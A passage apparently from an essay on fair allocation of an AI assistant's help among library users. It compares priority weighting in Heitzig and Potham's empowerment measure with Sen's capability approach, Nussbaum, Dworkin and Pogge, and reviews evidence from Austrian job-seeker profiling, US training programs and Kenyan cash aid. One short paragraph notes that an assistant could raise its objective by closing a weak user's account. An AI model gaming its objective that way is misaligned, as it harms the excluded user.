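Unlike P and the sum rule, proportional fairness doesn't require the assistant to compare one person's bits with another's. If the designer counted each of Ruth's gains as twice as many bits, the division would stay the same, because doubling all her gains doesn't change their percentages.

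But proportional fairness also ignores need. If A started with 6 bits and B with none, each would still get five hours, as long as their gains per hour stayed constant. A prioritarian would object to this, but someone who thinks users have equal claims to a public service might not.

A proportionally fair scheduler usually ranks phones by the speed each could get now, divided by the average speed it has been getting. So a customer with a weak signal gets a turn when the signal is better than usual for that customer. A library assistant could similarly save some of Paul's hours for the mornings when he concentrates best.

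The sum rule is itself proportionally fair if the quantity to divide fairly is each person's number of outcomes, even though it gives B nothing in Example 1. A person's bits are the logarithm of that number, so maximizing total bits maximizes the sum of the logarithms, which is what proportional fairness requires.

### An objection from cases with one person

Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits at lower levels of well-being, even when the possible benefits would all go to the same person. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue that this is a mistake. They imagine someone who will develop either a very severe impairment or a slight one, and who must be treated before finding out which. One treatment helps only if the impairment is very severe, and would let her sit up all day on her own, though she would still need help to move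 about. The other helps only if the impairment is slight, and would cure it completely.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite survey data suggesting that people tend to be indifferent between the two treatments, and so treat the benefits as equal. A stranger choosing for this person could reasonably be indifferent too. Now suppose the stranger is choosing for a group, some of whom will have the very severe impairment and others the slight one. It seems the stranger should now favor the people who will be worse off. Prioritarians would favor the treatment for the very severe impairment in both cases, so they can't explain why it matters whether the benefits go to different people or to different possible futures of one person.

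Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies to Otsuka and Voorhoeve among others, and argues that expected benefits can be a poor guide to what anyone should do. Suppose one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at level 10 and the other is at level 80, but nobody knows which is which. One act would raise whoever is at 10 to 20. The other would raise whoever is at 80 to 91. Each man's expected gain is 5 points from the first act and 5.5 from the second. But the second act would certainly leave a badly off person without help. Parfit concludes that the first act is right, despite its lower expected benefit.

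This reply is convincing when somebody will certainly be badly off, but it doesn't cover the case with one patient, who may never be badly off. Parfit's next case is closer to that one. Tom and Ted are now equally likely to be both at level 10 or both at level 80, so their interests never conflict. Parfit still favors the act that helps them if they are badly off. He adds that egalitarians should agree, because Tom and Ted would then be worse off than most other people, who are at level 50. Someone who thinks a person's low position matters only when others compete for the same benefit will not accept this, since nobody else stands to lose.

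*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) also defends prioritarianism against Otsuka and Voorhoeve. *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (O'Brien 2026) examines a case of Otsuka's that appears to favor prioritarians, because they can explain why one of its outcomes seems better than the other and egalitarians seem unable to.

The objection applies to an assistant that maximizes Heitzig and Potham's long-term objective. Suppose Paul is its only user, and next week he is equally likely to have 0 bits or 3. The assistant can prepare help that would add 1 bit if he has 0, or help that would add 1.2 bits if he has 3. The second option has the higher average gain, 0.6 bits compared with 0.5. But with ξ and the settings for time and uncertainty all at 1, the assistant picks the option with the smaller average shortfall, which is 0.31 for the first and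 0.53 for the second. It would choose the first even if the second added an unlimited number of bits, because the chance of a week at 0 bits would keep the second option's average shortfall at 0.5 or more. Paul might prefer to take the chance, but the assistant applies its own caution to his future without asking him.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms also permit a less cautious version, in which the assistant computes a value for each possible future and averages the results. Heitzig and Potham reject it because they want the assistant to reduce uncertainty. In a single decision affecting only Paul, this version would rank the options by average bits, so the assistant would choose the second. It would still give priority to whoever had less power within each possible future. If Tom's and Ted's levels were bits, its ranking would match Parfit's when one of them is certain to be badly off and differ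 when their levels rise and fall together. A designer who accepts Otsuka and Voorhoeve's objection could therefore keep priority between people without applying it across one person's possible futures.

### Choosing ξ and the scale

The value of ξ expresses how much one person's gain should count against another's, so no experiment can reveal the right one. A designer could instead ask people about concrete trades. Suppose Ruth has 3 bits and Paul has 1, and people are asked how much Ruth should give up so that Paul can gain a small fraction of a bit. Someone who would accept a loss up to four times as large as Paul's gain is choosing a ξ of 1, and someone who would accept up to sixteen times is choosing a ξ of 2. The answers would mean little unless people understood what a bit would do for Ruth and for Paul.

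The unit also affects how much priority a given ξ gives to people with less power. One more outcome counts 16 times as much for someone with 4 outcomes as for someone with 64 under the sum rule, and 256 times as much with ξ at 1. Someone who thinks each new outcome is an equal benefit would say that the sum rule already gives strong priority to people with few options, while someone who thinks each bit is an equal benefit would say that it gives none. Parfit's condition that each unit be an equal benefit to whoever receives it must therefore be met first. Otherwise, nobody can tell how much of ξ is priority and how much is correction for a badly chosen unit.

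Because P depends only on differences, it treats a choice between people with 0 and 2 bits the same as a choice between people with 10 and 12, even though the less powerful person in the second case can already attain about a thousand goals. Parfit based priority on a person's absolute level, and many prioritarians would want the extra weight to fade once people have plenty, but Heitzig and Potham's delay axiom rules that out.

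Under priority weighting, worthless bits also reduce how much a person's later gains count. With ξ at 1, the 7 bits Ruth gets from her connected lamps reduce the weight of her later gains to 1/128 of what it would otherwise be. If she then needed help with an eviction notice, the assistant would treat her as one of the most powerful people in the library. Any strong form of priority weighting would disadvantage someone with many trivial options and few important ones.

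The designer also has to decide whether the weights should depend on a person's current power or their power over a lifetime. Parfit notes that the two often differ, because someone who is badly off now may have been much better off before and may be again. P uses current power. In the earlier thermostat example, P has the same value whether A always controls the thermostat or A and B take turns, because on any given day one person has 3 bits and the other has none. Heitzig and Potham's alternative, which first scores each person's power over a lifetime, can favor taking turns if ξ is large enough. They prefer to use current power partly because it is easier to compute and allows comparisons between generations.

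With ξ at 1, P even ranks sole control of the thermostat above settling each day's temperature by a coin toss, which would give each person about 0.78 bits. The shortfalls add up to 1.125 under sole control and about 1.16 under the coin toss. The coin toss ranks higher only when ξ is above about 1.1.

Finally, P depends on who is on the list of users. Each person with limited power adds a shortfall, so P falls when someone joins and rises when someone leaves, and it rises most when that person has the least power. At the library, an assistant that could close inactive accounts could raise P by closing Paul's, so the designer would have to keep the list of users out of the assistant's control. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to raise questions about population and about who counts, as welfare economics does.

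## Disability, conversion factors and the capability approach

Paul's situation at the library resembles an example about disability that the economist Amartya Sen first published in *On Economic Inequality* (1973). Sen used it again in *Equality of What?* (1979), the lecture that launched the capability approach. This approach judges people's situations by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do or be.

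In the example, two people share a fixed income. One is disabled and gets half as much utility from any given income as the other, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". Maximizing total utility means giving the disabled person less income. He is then worse off both because he gets less utility from the same income and because he has less income.

Suppose there are ten units of income to divide, the pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of his income, and the disabled person's is half the square root of his. Total utility is highest when the pleasure-wizard has 8 units and the disabled person has 2. Their utilities are then 2.83 and 0.71, whereas an equal split would give them 2.24 and 1.12. Compared with an equal split, the total is only about 5% higher, but the disabled person's utility is more than a third lower.

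Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, proves that something similar happens whenever one person's utility is a fixed fraction m of another's and each extra unit of income adds less than the one before. At the best division, the last unit of income must add the same amount for both people:

W′(income of the pleasure-wizard) = m × W′(income of the disabled person)

Here W′ is the slope of the pleasure-wizard's utility curve, and this slope falls as income rises. Because m is less than 1, the slope must be lower at his income than at the other person's, so he must have more income.

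Sen's objection applies only to people who have less and also gain less from additional resources. He points out that someone with low utility may still gain more than others from the next unit of income, in which case utilitarians would favor them. The sum rule did this in Example 2, giving B all ten hours when he and A gained outcomes at the same rate.

### The weak equity axiom

Sen proposed a rule for such cases, the weak equity axiom. If one person is worse off than another whenever they have the same income, the best division of income must not give that person less than the other. Sen notes that his 1973 version was stricter and required giving that person more.

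In Example 1, A and B have equal power at zero hours, but B has less than A whenever both have had the same positive number of hours. The stricter version therefore requires the assistant to give B more than five of the ten hours. As the earlier calculation showed, priority weighting does this only when ξ is above 4/3. At exactly 4/3, each person gets five hours, which satisfies the weaker version.

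The value of ξ that the axiom requires depends on how much B gains. If A gains a bits an hour and B gains b, they get five hours each when:

ξ = log₂(a/b) / [5(a − b)]

If A gains 0.4 bits an hour, this is 4/3 when B gains 0.1, and about 2.7 when he gains 0.01. It rises without limit as B's rate approaches zero, so no single value of ξ satisfies the axiom for everyone. In the original version of Example 2, a ξ of about 0.08 is enough, because B starts with so much less control that even a slight priority for the less powerful gives him half the hours.

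A designer might like the axiom because it requires little information. The assistant has to know which of two people would have less power with the same help, but not how much less, or how much anyone would gain. So it could apply the axiom even if its estimates in bits were unreliable, as long as it ranked people correctly.

Ignoring the size of gains is also the axiom's main weakness. It gives B more than half of the hours even if they do almost nothing for him and a great deal for A. In his lecture, Sen accepted that the axiom was "unnecessarily demanding" as a reason to reject utilitarianism, and credited James Griffin with a telling critique of the axiom. A person can reject utilitarianism just by holding that disadvantage should count alongside the size of the possible gains, as it does in priority weighting.

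### Why people get different amounts from the same help

In the capability approach, a conversion factor is anything that determines how much a person gets from a resource. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns sorts these factors into three kinds. Personal factors include physical condition and reading skill, social factors include laws and customs, and environmental factors include climate, roads and buildings. Paul's stroke is a personal factor. A housing office that hangs up on callers who speak slowly would be a social factor, and having the nearest bus stop at the top of a steep hill would be an environmental one.

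London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, put these ideas into a formula for judging whether an AI system really helps somebody:

b = f(x; s, c)

Here b is the set of things a person does and is, which the capability approach calls functionings. The person's resources are x, their characteristics are c, the conditions of their society are s, and f is the way they choose to use what they have. A two-story house that is safe shelter for a person with strong legs may stop being safe for them as they age. A person who reads well may still be unable to get books if the libraries are all in cities and no bus goes there.

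At any moment people can choose x and f, but not c or s. A person's freedom is the set of functionings they could choose. Over a longer period, c and s can also change, for instance when someone learns to read a second language or campaigns for a bus route.

Economists have estimated the monetary cost of poor conversion. One common method compares households with the same income, some with a disabled member and some without, on an indicator of their standard of living, such as whether they can save or replace worn-out furniture. The extra cost of disability is the additional income that a household with a disabled member would need to match the others' standard of living. With this method, Zachary Morris and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an American household with an adult whose disability limits their work needs about 28% more income, or roughly $17,700 a year. In Britain, the charity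 Scope put the average extra cost in 2024 at £1,010 a month for households with a disabled adult or child.

This method captures more than a list of special purchases would, because it records a lower standard of living for a family that goes without a holiday to pay for taxis. But the result depends on the choice of indicator, and an average hides large differences between a mild hearing loss and a need for round-the-clock care. The estimates are also specific to particular places, since the same person would need fewer taxis in a town with accessible buses.

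No one has made such an estimate for hours of an assistant's help, and the percentage for income may not carry over. If it did, and B needed 28% more time than A for the same gain, he would gain about 0.31 bits an hour when A gained 0.4. His disadvantage would be much smaller than in Example 1, but the sum rule would still give him nothing.

### What empowerment has in common with capability

Empowerment and capability both concern what people could do, whatever they end up doing. Heitzig and Potham say that the capability approach inspired their measure of individual power, which is based on the goals a person can attain.

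This makes both measures less likely than utility to overlook disadvantages that people have learned to live with. Sen imagines that the disabled person is no less happy than anyone else, perhaps because he has a cheerful temperament, expects little, or believes he will be rewarded in an afterlife. A utilitarian would have no reason to give him more, and neither would someone who wanted everybody to be equally happy. Sen thinks he still has a claim, because he can't move around as others can.

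An assistant that measures individual power would also count this as a loss, because it considers goals a person might have, not just their current ones. But it could lose this advantage if it adopted the compromise Heitzig and Potham mention, which gives more weight to the goals a person probably holds. If Paul stopped thinking about travel after his stroke, the assistant would infer that travel doesn't matter to him and spend less time making it possible.

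Sen lists basic capabilities such as being able to move around, get enough to eat, have clothes and shelter, and take part in community life. The empowerment measure has no such list, so it gives an important ability, such as being able to see a doctor, no more weight than a trivial one, such as being able to play one more song.

London and Heidari would call most benefits from extra songs weak. They count a benefit as meaningful only if it improves a person's basic capabilities or helps them live the kind of life they most value on reflection. Their example of a weak benefit is a smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for a phone to play music, which for many users does nothing to advance their plans. Ruth's connected lamps would also be a weak benefit, unless she had trouble reaching the switches.

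They also keep a person's access to each basic capability on its own scale, with its own minimum, so a surplus in one doesn't cancel a shortfall in another. Measuring empowerment in bits puts everything on a single scale, so an assistant can offset Paul's lack of medical care in the total by giving him enough songs.

Heitzig and Potham chose not to use a list of fundamental capabilities. They object that such a list is difficult to compile, and that an AI system would need a deep understanding of what things mean to people to apply London and Heidari's account. London and Heidari themselves advise against programming a computer to check their conditions. They intend their formulas as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers.

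A measure of empowerment also leaves out why someone converts help poorly. Suppose Paul gains only 0.1 bits an hour from an assistant's help because of his stroke, and another user gains the same amount because he refuses to use any form that isn't handwritten on good paper. An assistant that considers only bits will treat them alike, and under priority weighting it would give both of them extra help. Sen discusses a similar objection to equalizing utility, that it would give more income to people who need champagne and caviar to be as happy as others are with a sandwich and beer. Rawls avoided this by measuring people's shares of general-purpose goods, such as income and liberties, and holding people responsible for their tastes. But that also made Paul's stroke irrelevant to his share. The capability approach can justify extra help for Paul's stroke without justifying it for the other user's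 taste in paper, because that user is able to fill in an ordinary form.

Measuring capabilities instead of bits wouldn't by itself prevent neglect, because the capability approach is mainly a theory of what to measure and leaves open how to combine the measurements. Sen says an index of basic capabilities could be used in many ways, including adding up people's gains as utilitarians do. An assistant that maximized total capability could still give all ten hours to whoever gained most from them.

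### One repair for many people

Many disability activists argue that people are disabled less by their bodies than by surroundings built for everyone else. This affects which people seem hard for an AI assistant to help.

Suppose the library's booking site works only with a mouse, and some users can't use one. The assistant can operate the site for these users one at a time, and each hour of help adds 0.1 bits for the user it is helping. It could instead spend six hours rebuilding the site to work with a keyboard and with a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud. The new site would immediately add 0.5 bits for each of these users. As in Example 1, everyone starts with 1 bit, and A gains 0.4 bits from each hour of help.

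If only one person needs the new site, rebuilding it is a poor use of time, because the same six hours of direct help would give that person 0.6 bits or A 2.4 bits. If five people need it, rebuilding it adds 2.5 bits, which is more than A would gain, so an assistant following the sum rule will rebuild it. With ξ at 1, two such users are enough for the assistant to make that choice.

The individual users are the same in both cases, but empowering a group takes fewer hours per person because one repair helps them all. So the assistant can't work out each person's gain per hour separately, as the earlier formulas assumed. If it counted the full six hours against the first user it considered, it would never rebuild the site. It would also never do so if it planned only one hour at a time, since a half-finished site helps nobody.

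The sum rule still neglects anyone whose impairment is rare. Another user who needs a six-hour repair that would help nobody else is in the same position as the only user who doesn't use a mouse. Some effects of a stroke, such as exhaustion, would also remain however well the library designed its website.

London and Heidari treat the choice between adding to people's resources, improving their abilities and changing their surroundings as always an ethical one. It is partly a question of who should bear the burden. If the company that built the booking site had made it accessible, the library would not have to spend six of its ten hours on repairs. An assistant that compares only gains per hour cannot take the company's failure into account. It finds only that some of the library's users take more time to help.

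### Full compensation and the bottomless pit

Giving B enough hours to end with as much power as A would compensate him completely for poor conversion, which may seem fair if he didn't choose that disadvantage. In Example 1 this gives the same division as maximin, so B would need nearly all of the assistant's time if he gained only 0.01 bits an hour. Philosophers call this the bottomless pit objection, because some people's needs could absorb nearly everything a society has without ever making them equal to others.

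Sen criticizes the maximin rule on similar grounds, considering a version that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. This version ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above 4 and 1, and also above 10 and 1, regardless of how much each person gains or loses. The number of people who lose doesn't affect the ranking either, so the interests of the worst-off person can override those of a billion others.

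Sen reports a proof that if a rule always favors the worse off of two people when nobody else is affected, however small the gain, it must also favor the worst-off person against any number of others. The proof assumes two common conditions, that the rule can rank outcomes whatever people's utilities are and that its ranking of two outcomes depends only on the utilities in those two. Under these conditions, a designer can't always favor the worse off in two-person cases and count heads in the others. Heitzig and Potham's formula avoids this result because it doesn't always favor the worse off of two people.

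The table shows how this affects B in Example 1 as his gain per hour falls. A always gains 0.4 bits an hour.

| B's gain per hour | Hours for B under full compensation | Hours for B with ξ at 2 | ξ at which B gets five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bits | 6.67 | 5.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 bits | 8.00 | 6.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.05 bits | 8.89 | 5.56 | 1.71 |
| 0.01 bits | 9.76 | 3.27 | 2.73 |
| 0.001 bits | 9.98 | 0 | 4.33 |

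With ξ at 2, B gets more than half of the hours if his disadvantage in conversion is moderate, as the weak equity axiom requires. If the disadvantage is severe, he gets fewer than half, and eventually none as it worsens. Priority weighting therefore avoids the bottomless pit by giving little or no help to the people who convert it least well. When the disadvantage is severe, B gets less help the worse his conversion is, which is what Sen objected to in utilitarianism.

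A defender of the weighting can reply that giving B 3.27 hours already lowers A's empowerment by about 1.3 bits and raises B's by only 0.03. If the hours do so little for B, A has a serious complaint about losing more of them.

The objection also depends on how many people share the burden. Suppose a hundred people have 1,000 hours, still ten each on average, and one of them gains 0.01 bits an hour while the others gain 0.4. Full compensation now takes about 288 hours instead of nearly all the available time. Each of the others gives up about 2.8 of their ten hours, and everyone ends with about 3.9 bits.

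With ξ at 2, that one person gets about 98 hours, nearly ten times an equal share. If the person gained 0.1 bits an hour instead, they would get only 29 hours. In the larger group, priority weighting therefore gives more help to the person who converts worse, the reverse of its effect with two people. With so many more hours available, the others can move far ahead, which gives B's small gains much more weight.

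These figures assume that B gains the same amount from every hour he gets. If he were exhausted after five hours a week, a larger budget would not help him catch up. Even so, a library where one user in a hundred needs very expensive help is in a much better position than one where half do.

### Raising everyone to a minimum

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, uses a threshold to limit how much compensation people are owed. Her theory requires a society to bring everyone up to that threshold in each of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. It doesn't require equality above the threshold.

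Suppose the minimum in Example 1 were 1.5 bits. B could reach it in five hours, which would leave five for A. If A gained 0.05 bits an hour, he would need all ten hours. At 0.01 bits an hour he would need fifty, which is the library's whole budget for five weeks, provided he kept what he gained. So a threshold limits the resources spent on people who can reach it fairly easily, but the bottomless pit problem can still arise for people below it who gain very slowly.

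London and Heidari let the threshold depend on a person's own characteristics, because a disability may be so profound that someone couldn't reach the usual minimum in some capability, such as control over their environment, and no one can have a duty to do the impossible. But a designer may wrongly treat a threshold as impossible when it only takes a long time to reach. B can reach 1.5 bits in fifty hours, but an assistant that lowered his threshold to 1.1 would need only ten hours and could report that it had met its obligations to him. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum keeps a single list of capabilities for everyone, including people with severe cognitive disabilities, partly because a lower standard would let governments do too little for them.

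Thresholds also don't settle whom to help first when several people are below the line. An assistant might try to get as many people over the line as possible. Suppose ten other users each have 1.4 bits and could reach 1.5 with one hour of help each, while B needs five hours. With ten hours to give, the assistant would help the other ten, who need less help because they are already near the line, and leave B where he was. A designer who wanted to avoid this would need to give priority to people far below the threshold, and would again have to choose how much priority to give.

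London and Heidari's conditions assess an AI system's effect on one person at a time, so they don't settle this question. An interaction is permissible only if it doesn't leave a person unable to live above the minimum and doesn't take away their chance to live the lives they would most value. An assistant that ignores Paul meets both conditions because it doesn't change which lives he is able to live. London and Heidari also hold that everyone is entitled to the minimum, and that a society should correct the situation when someone is forced to live below it. This gives Paul a claim on the library or the state, but doesn't establish how many of the assistant's hours he should have.

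### The insurance people would have bought

Another way to limit compensation is to ask what people would have paid to insure themselves against disability. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, first observes that people made equal in one way may become unequal in another, since people with the same income will almost certainly differ in how satisfied they are with their lives. He went on to argue for equality of resources, which includes a hypothetical insurance market for disability.

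Real insurance can't help people who are born with a disability. Pomona College's course notes *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) explain that a policy against blindness would cost someone born blind more than their care would. Dworkin therefore asks how much coverage the average person would buy if everyone had the same risk of becoming disabled. The government would then collect the premiums as taxes and pay the benefits to disabled people.

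Dworkin used the same test for health care. In the version that Crooked Timber's *Dworkin, death-panels, drug research etc* (2009) describes, people live in a society with a just distribution of wealth. They know what every treatment costs and how well it works, but not their own chance of getting any particular illness. A fair system should provide whatever care they would buy in a free market under these conditions.

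This avoids the bottomless pit because insurance costs money, and people would not give up most of their income while healthy to pay for care that would do them very little good. But it also means disabled people will not end up equal to others. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* points out that someone may get a generous payment and still envy what others have, and that some disabilities may be so severe that no transfer could prevent this.

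Hypothetical insurance can give the same result as the sum rule when applied to the library. If someone had an even chance of being A or B in Example 1 and cared only about their average number of bits, they would reserve all ten hours for the case where they turned out to be A. In the 1980s the economist John Roemer made this kind of objection to Dworkin, arguing that hypothetical insurance can leave disabled people worse off than no insurance would.

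A more cautious person would give B some of the hours. If the strength of their caution is ξ and they judge their prospects by the formula Heitzig and Potham use for a group, they will choose the same division of hours that priority weighting gives.

The insurance test offers a way to choose ξ. A designer could ask people how much help they would give up while healthy to have more after a stroke, instead of asking how much Ruth should sacrifice for Paul. But people who object to choosing for others on the basis of self-interest will not think the two questions have the same answer. The test also assumes that people can accurately imagine life after a stroke.

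Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) raises two further objections. Nobody bought this insurance, so it is unclear why anyone should be bound by its terms. And the policy the average person would buy may not cover what a disabled person needs. If it leaves someone without adequate food or housing, it is hard to maintain that society treats their life as equally important. A designer could meet the second objection by guaranteeing everyone a minimum and using the insurance policy only to determine how much help people get above it.

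### Equal shares of help

The philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that a just society should give people fair shares of resources without adjusting those shares for how well each person can convert them. At the library, the simplest form of this view would give Ruth and Paul five hours each. If they gain as much per hour as A and B in Example 1, Ruth finishes 1.5 bits ahead of Paul.

Equal shares satisfy the weaker version of the weak equity axiom, because Paul gets no fewer hours than Ruth. Sen notes that dividing income equally fails his stricter version, which requires giving more to the person who is worse off. An equal division also doesn't require the assistant to measure anyone's power, so it can't neglect Paul by underestimating how well he chooses or be misled by Ruth's lamps.

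Pogge objects to the capability approach mainly because it requires ranking people's natural endowments. To give Paul extra help, an official or a program must first classify his mind and body as worse than other people's, and he may find this insulting. Pogge would rather see people as different without treating any of them as having less overall. A person who sees badly may hear well, and anyone applying the capability approach has to decide whether the good hearing makes up for the bad sight.

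He also argues that his view can explain why many of the disadvantages disabled people face are unjust. A society that designs its roads, schools and websites around people with typical bodies has not given everyone a fair share of those common resources. On this view, the library should rebuild its booking site because users who can't operate a mouse have paid for a site they can't use, whether or not they are worse off than others.

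Capability theorists reply that we need the same facts about people's bodies either way. The library can't know that its site excludes some users without asking what they can do with it. Sen accuses Rawls, who also measured people's shares in goods, of a kind of fetishism, because goods matter for what they do for people. He thinks variations in people's needs are too common to leave out, since they depend on health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size. Rawls had warned that hard cases can distort moral judgment by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen answers that leaving disability out to avoid that mistake may guarantee the opposite one.

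In reply to the charge of insult, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people can claim the capabilities they need to take part in society as equals without presenting themselves as inferior, just as they can when they ask for a ramp. Such a claim still requires some information about the person. An assistant that offered Paul a choice of formats, and let him ask for more time without proving that he needed it, would learn less about him than one that tested how fast he worked. But it might also give extra time to people who wanted it and didn't need it.

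The seriousness of the remaining gap depends on what Ruth's extra 1.5 bits let her do. If they let her choose among more films, Pogge could reasonably say that the library has treated both of them fairly. If they let her appeal against an eviction while Paul still can't contact his landlord, equal hours have left him without something that Sen and Nussbaum would both count as a basic capability.

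## Evidence from programs that direct help to whoever gains most

No organization appears to have used an AI that divides its help to maximize people's total empowerment. But for decades, employment offices, charities and health services have often had to choose between helping the people who would gain most and the people who have least. Researchers have measured the effects of some of their programs in jobs, spending and years of life rather than bits of empowerment. The results show how easily a program can misjudge who gains most.

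### Sorting job seekers by their chances

In October 2018 the Austrian employment service (AMS) announced a computer system that would estimate job seekers' chances of finding work, to help decide what support they got. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, reconstructed how it worked from technical and policy documents. The system used information including a person's age, sex, citizenship, health and work history, and the state of the local job market. It put people in a high group if they had at least a 66% chance of working for three of the next seven months, and in a low group if they had at most a 25% chance of working for six of the next 24 months. Everyone else went into a medium group.

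The AMS planned to spend most of its money on the medium group. It expected the high group to find work anyway and believed expensive programs did too little for the low group, who would get cheaper counseling from outside providers. Advisers could override the computer's grouping.

The plan follows the reasoning of the sum rule, since it sends help where the service expects the most employment for its money. But the system estimated who would find work, not how much anyone would gain from help. The AMS assumed from experience that people in the middle would gain most. In the library's terms, it used something like a person's score in place of the gain from the next hour.

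The public argument was mostly about sex and disability. Such a model adds up a number for each of a person's characteristics and converts the total into a probability. A lower total could bring a person either less help or more. In the example the developers published, being a woman lowered the total by 0.14. If that figure applied to both probabilities, a woman who otherwise matched a man with a 26% long-term chance would have about 23%, so she would fall into the low group and lose access to most programs. A woman who otherwise matched a man with a 67% short-term chance would have about 64%, so she would leave the high group and gain access to those programs.

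The system counted care duties only for women. The head of the AMS justified this by saying that such duties had little effect on men's job prospects. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, reported that disabled people also got lower scores, and thought the system very likely broke anti-discrimination law. The AMS replied that it was only describing the "harsh reality" of the labor market. Allhutter and colleagues object that the system could make that reality harsher, because people who get less help due to low predicted chances may stay out of work longer, and their records then lower the predictions for people like them.

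Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, tested the assumption behind the plan. They rebuilt the system as closely as they could and applied it to people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before the system could have influenced who got help. They matched people who had entered a program with similar people who hadn't, and compared what share of each group had unsubsidized jobs three years later. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

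| Program | Gain in the medium group | Gain in the low group |
|---|---|---|
| Training from outside providers | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Subsidies for courses people chose | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Temporary jobs in public or non-profit work | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with similar unemployed people | 18.3 | 23.9 |
| Wage subsidies, compared with people who found an unsubsidized job that month | 1.0 | 0.0 |

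The two rows for wage subsidies are the limits of a range. The first assumes that none of the subsidized jobs would have existed without the subsidy, and the second assumes that all of them would have. According to an earlier Austrian estimate, about half would have.

Only training from outside providers clearly favored the medium group. The temporary jobs did more for the low group, even though its prospects were worse. Among similar people who weren't in the program, only 18% of the low group had unsubsidized work after three years, compared with 39% of the medium group. Moving money to the medium group would therefore have taken some from people who gained more. Eppel and colleagues also found that gains varied widely within each group, so three groups were too few to show who would benefit.

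Advisers chose who entered each program, so this was not a randomized trial, and they may have picked the people in the low group who were most likely to benefit. The comparison also measures the gain per participant, while the sum rule depends on the gain per euro. A related publication, *Algorithmic Profiling*, claims only that there is no systematic evidence of smaller effects for people with low chances. Even that weaker claim removes the AMS's main reason for the change.

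The system was never used nationwide. Austria's data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, a few months before the planned start. A federal court sided with the AMS that December, but the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), overturned the ruling and ordered a new review. In September 2025 the federal court sided with the AMS again. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) explains that the court ruled this way because advisers kept the final decision and could draw on other information. By then the AMS had deleted everything connected with the system. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that almost all of the investment of about €2.5 million was lost, and quotes the head of the AMS as saying that the service will not revive the system.

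### Rewarding programs for picking easy cases

A service can also favor easy cases without any computer model, if its funders judge it by its clients' results. Suppose a training center can take one of two applicants. The first has a 70% chance of finding work without training and a 72% chance with it. The second would go from 20% to 35%. The center's record will look better if it takes the first, a choice economists call creaming, although training would do far more for the second.

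The United States ran a large job training program with incentives of this kind from the early 1980s until 2000, under the Job Training Partnership Act. Training centers could earn extra money by meeting targets for their trainees' employment and wages soon after training. In 2002 the economists James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith published a study of these targets that drew on a randomized trial of the program. They found that centers responded to the targets, but that trainees' short-term results were only weakly related to how much the training helped them in the long run. Sometimes better short-term results went with smaller long-run gains.

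So the centers' incentives to pick easy cases had little to do with who gained. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith estimated that creaming, or picking the most employable applicants, had little effect on the program's total benefit, even though it left out people who needed help more. But in an earlier study of one center in Texas, Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber found that staff tended to favor less employable applicants despite the targets.

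Choosing the people with the worst predicted outcomes doesn't reliably find those who gain most from help. Eppel and colleagues describe a Kentucky program that required early job services for people whom a model predicted would claim unemployment benefits for a long time. The program shortened claims and raised earnings on average, but people with longer predicted claims did not systematically gain more than people with shorter ones.

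Estimating the gains directly has worked better, at least on paper. In a Swiss study that Eppel and colleagues review, caseworkers placed people in programs about as well as random assignment would have, while a statistical rule based on estimated gains did significantly better. This is the strongest support in the research on job services for an approach like the sum rule. It is less clear whether such a rule would change anything in practice. When Swiss offices gave caseworkers access to a statistical system in a field experiment, the caseworkers hardly changed what they did.

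### Cash aid in Kenya

In the job programs, the people with the worst prospects often gained at least as much as others. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, found a sharper conflict between helping the most deprived and helping those who gain most. They studied a charity that gave cash to poor households in rural Kenya. According to a project summary with the same title, the transfers were about $1,000 per household and the trial randomized 653 villages.

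The researchers had data on 4,749 eligible households. They trained one model to predict how much a household would consume without the money, and another to predict how much the money would raise its consumption. Only 26% of the poorest half of households were also in the half that would gain most, whereas about 50% would have been if poverty had nothing to do with gains.

A 2022 working-paper version reports that the poorest half consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most, but that the money raised household consumption by 64% more in the half that gained most than in the poorest half.

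Household size was the best predictor of both. The households that gained most averaged about six members, while the poorest averaged about three. The poorest were also three times as likely to be widows' households. Larger households may get more out of the same money because they can share costs. The working paper also suggests that some households have better opportunities to invest, since people who had recently applied for a loan tended to gain more.

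The conflict looks smaller on other measures. For income, 45% of the poorest half were also in the half that gained most. Household food consumption rose by $131 in the half that gained most and by $73 in the poorest half (in dollars adjusted for local prices). Food consumption per person rose by $32 and $25, respectively, and chance could explain the gap between the groups on either measure. A survey index of whether people had enough to eat showed some evidence that the poorest gained more. Each household had received the same sum regardless of size, which lowers the gain per person in large households. An assistant that scored households would face the same problem, because a family of six and a widow living alone might each count as one user.

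Haushofer and colleagues then asked which half of the households a planner should choose if an extra dollar counts for more when it goes to a poorer household. In one version, each doubling of a household's consumption divides the value of its next dollar by 2^ρ, so a higher ρ (rho) gives poorer households more priority.

This has a close parallel in Heitzig and Potham's formula. Suppose a household's bits were simply log₂ y, where y is its consumption. The sum rule would then value the next dollar in proportion to 1/y, so ρ would be 1. Under priority weighting, the household's shortfall would be:

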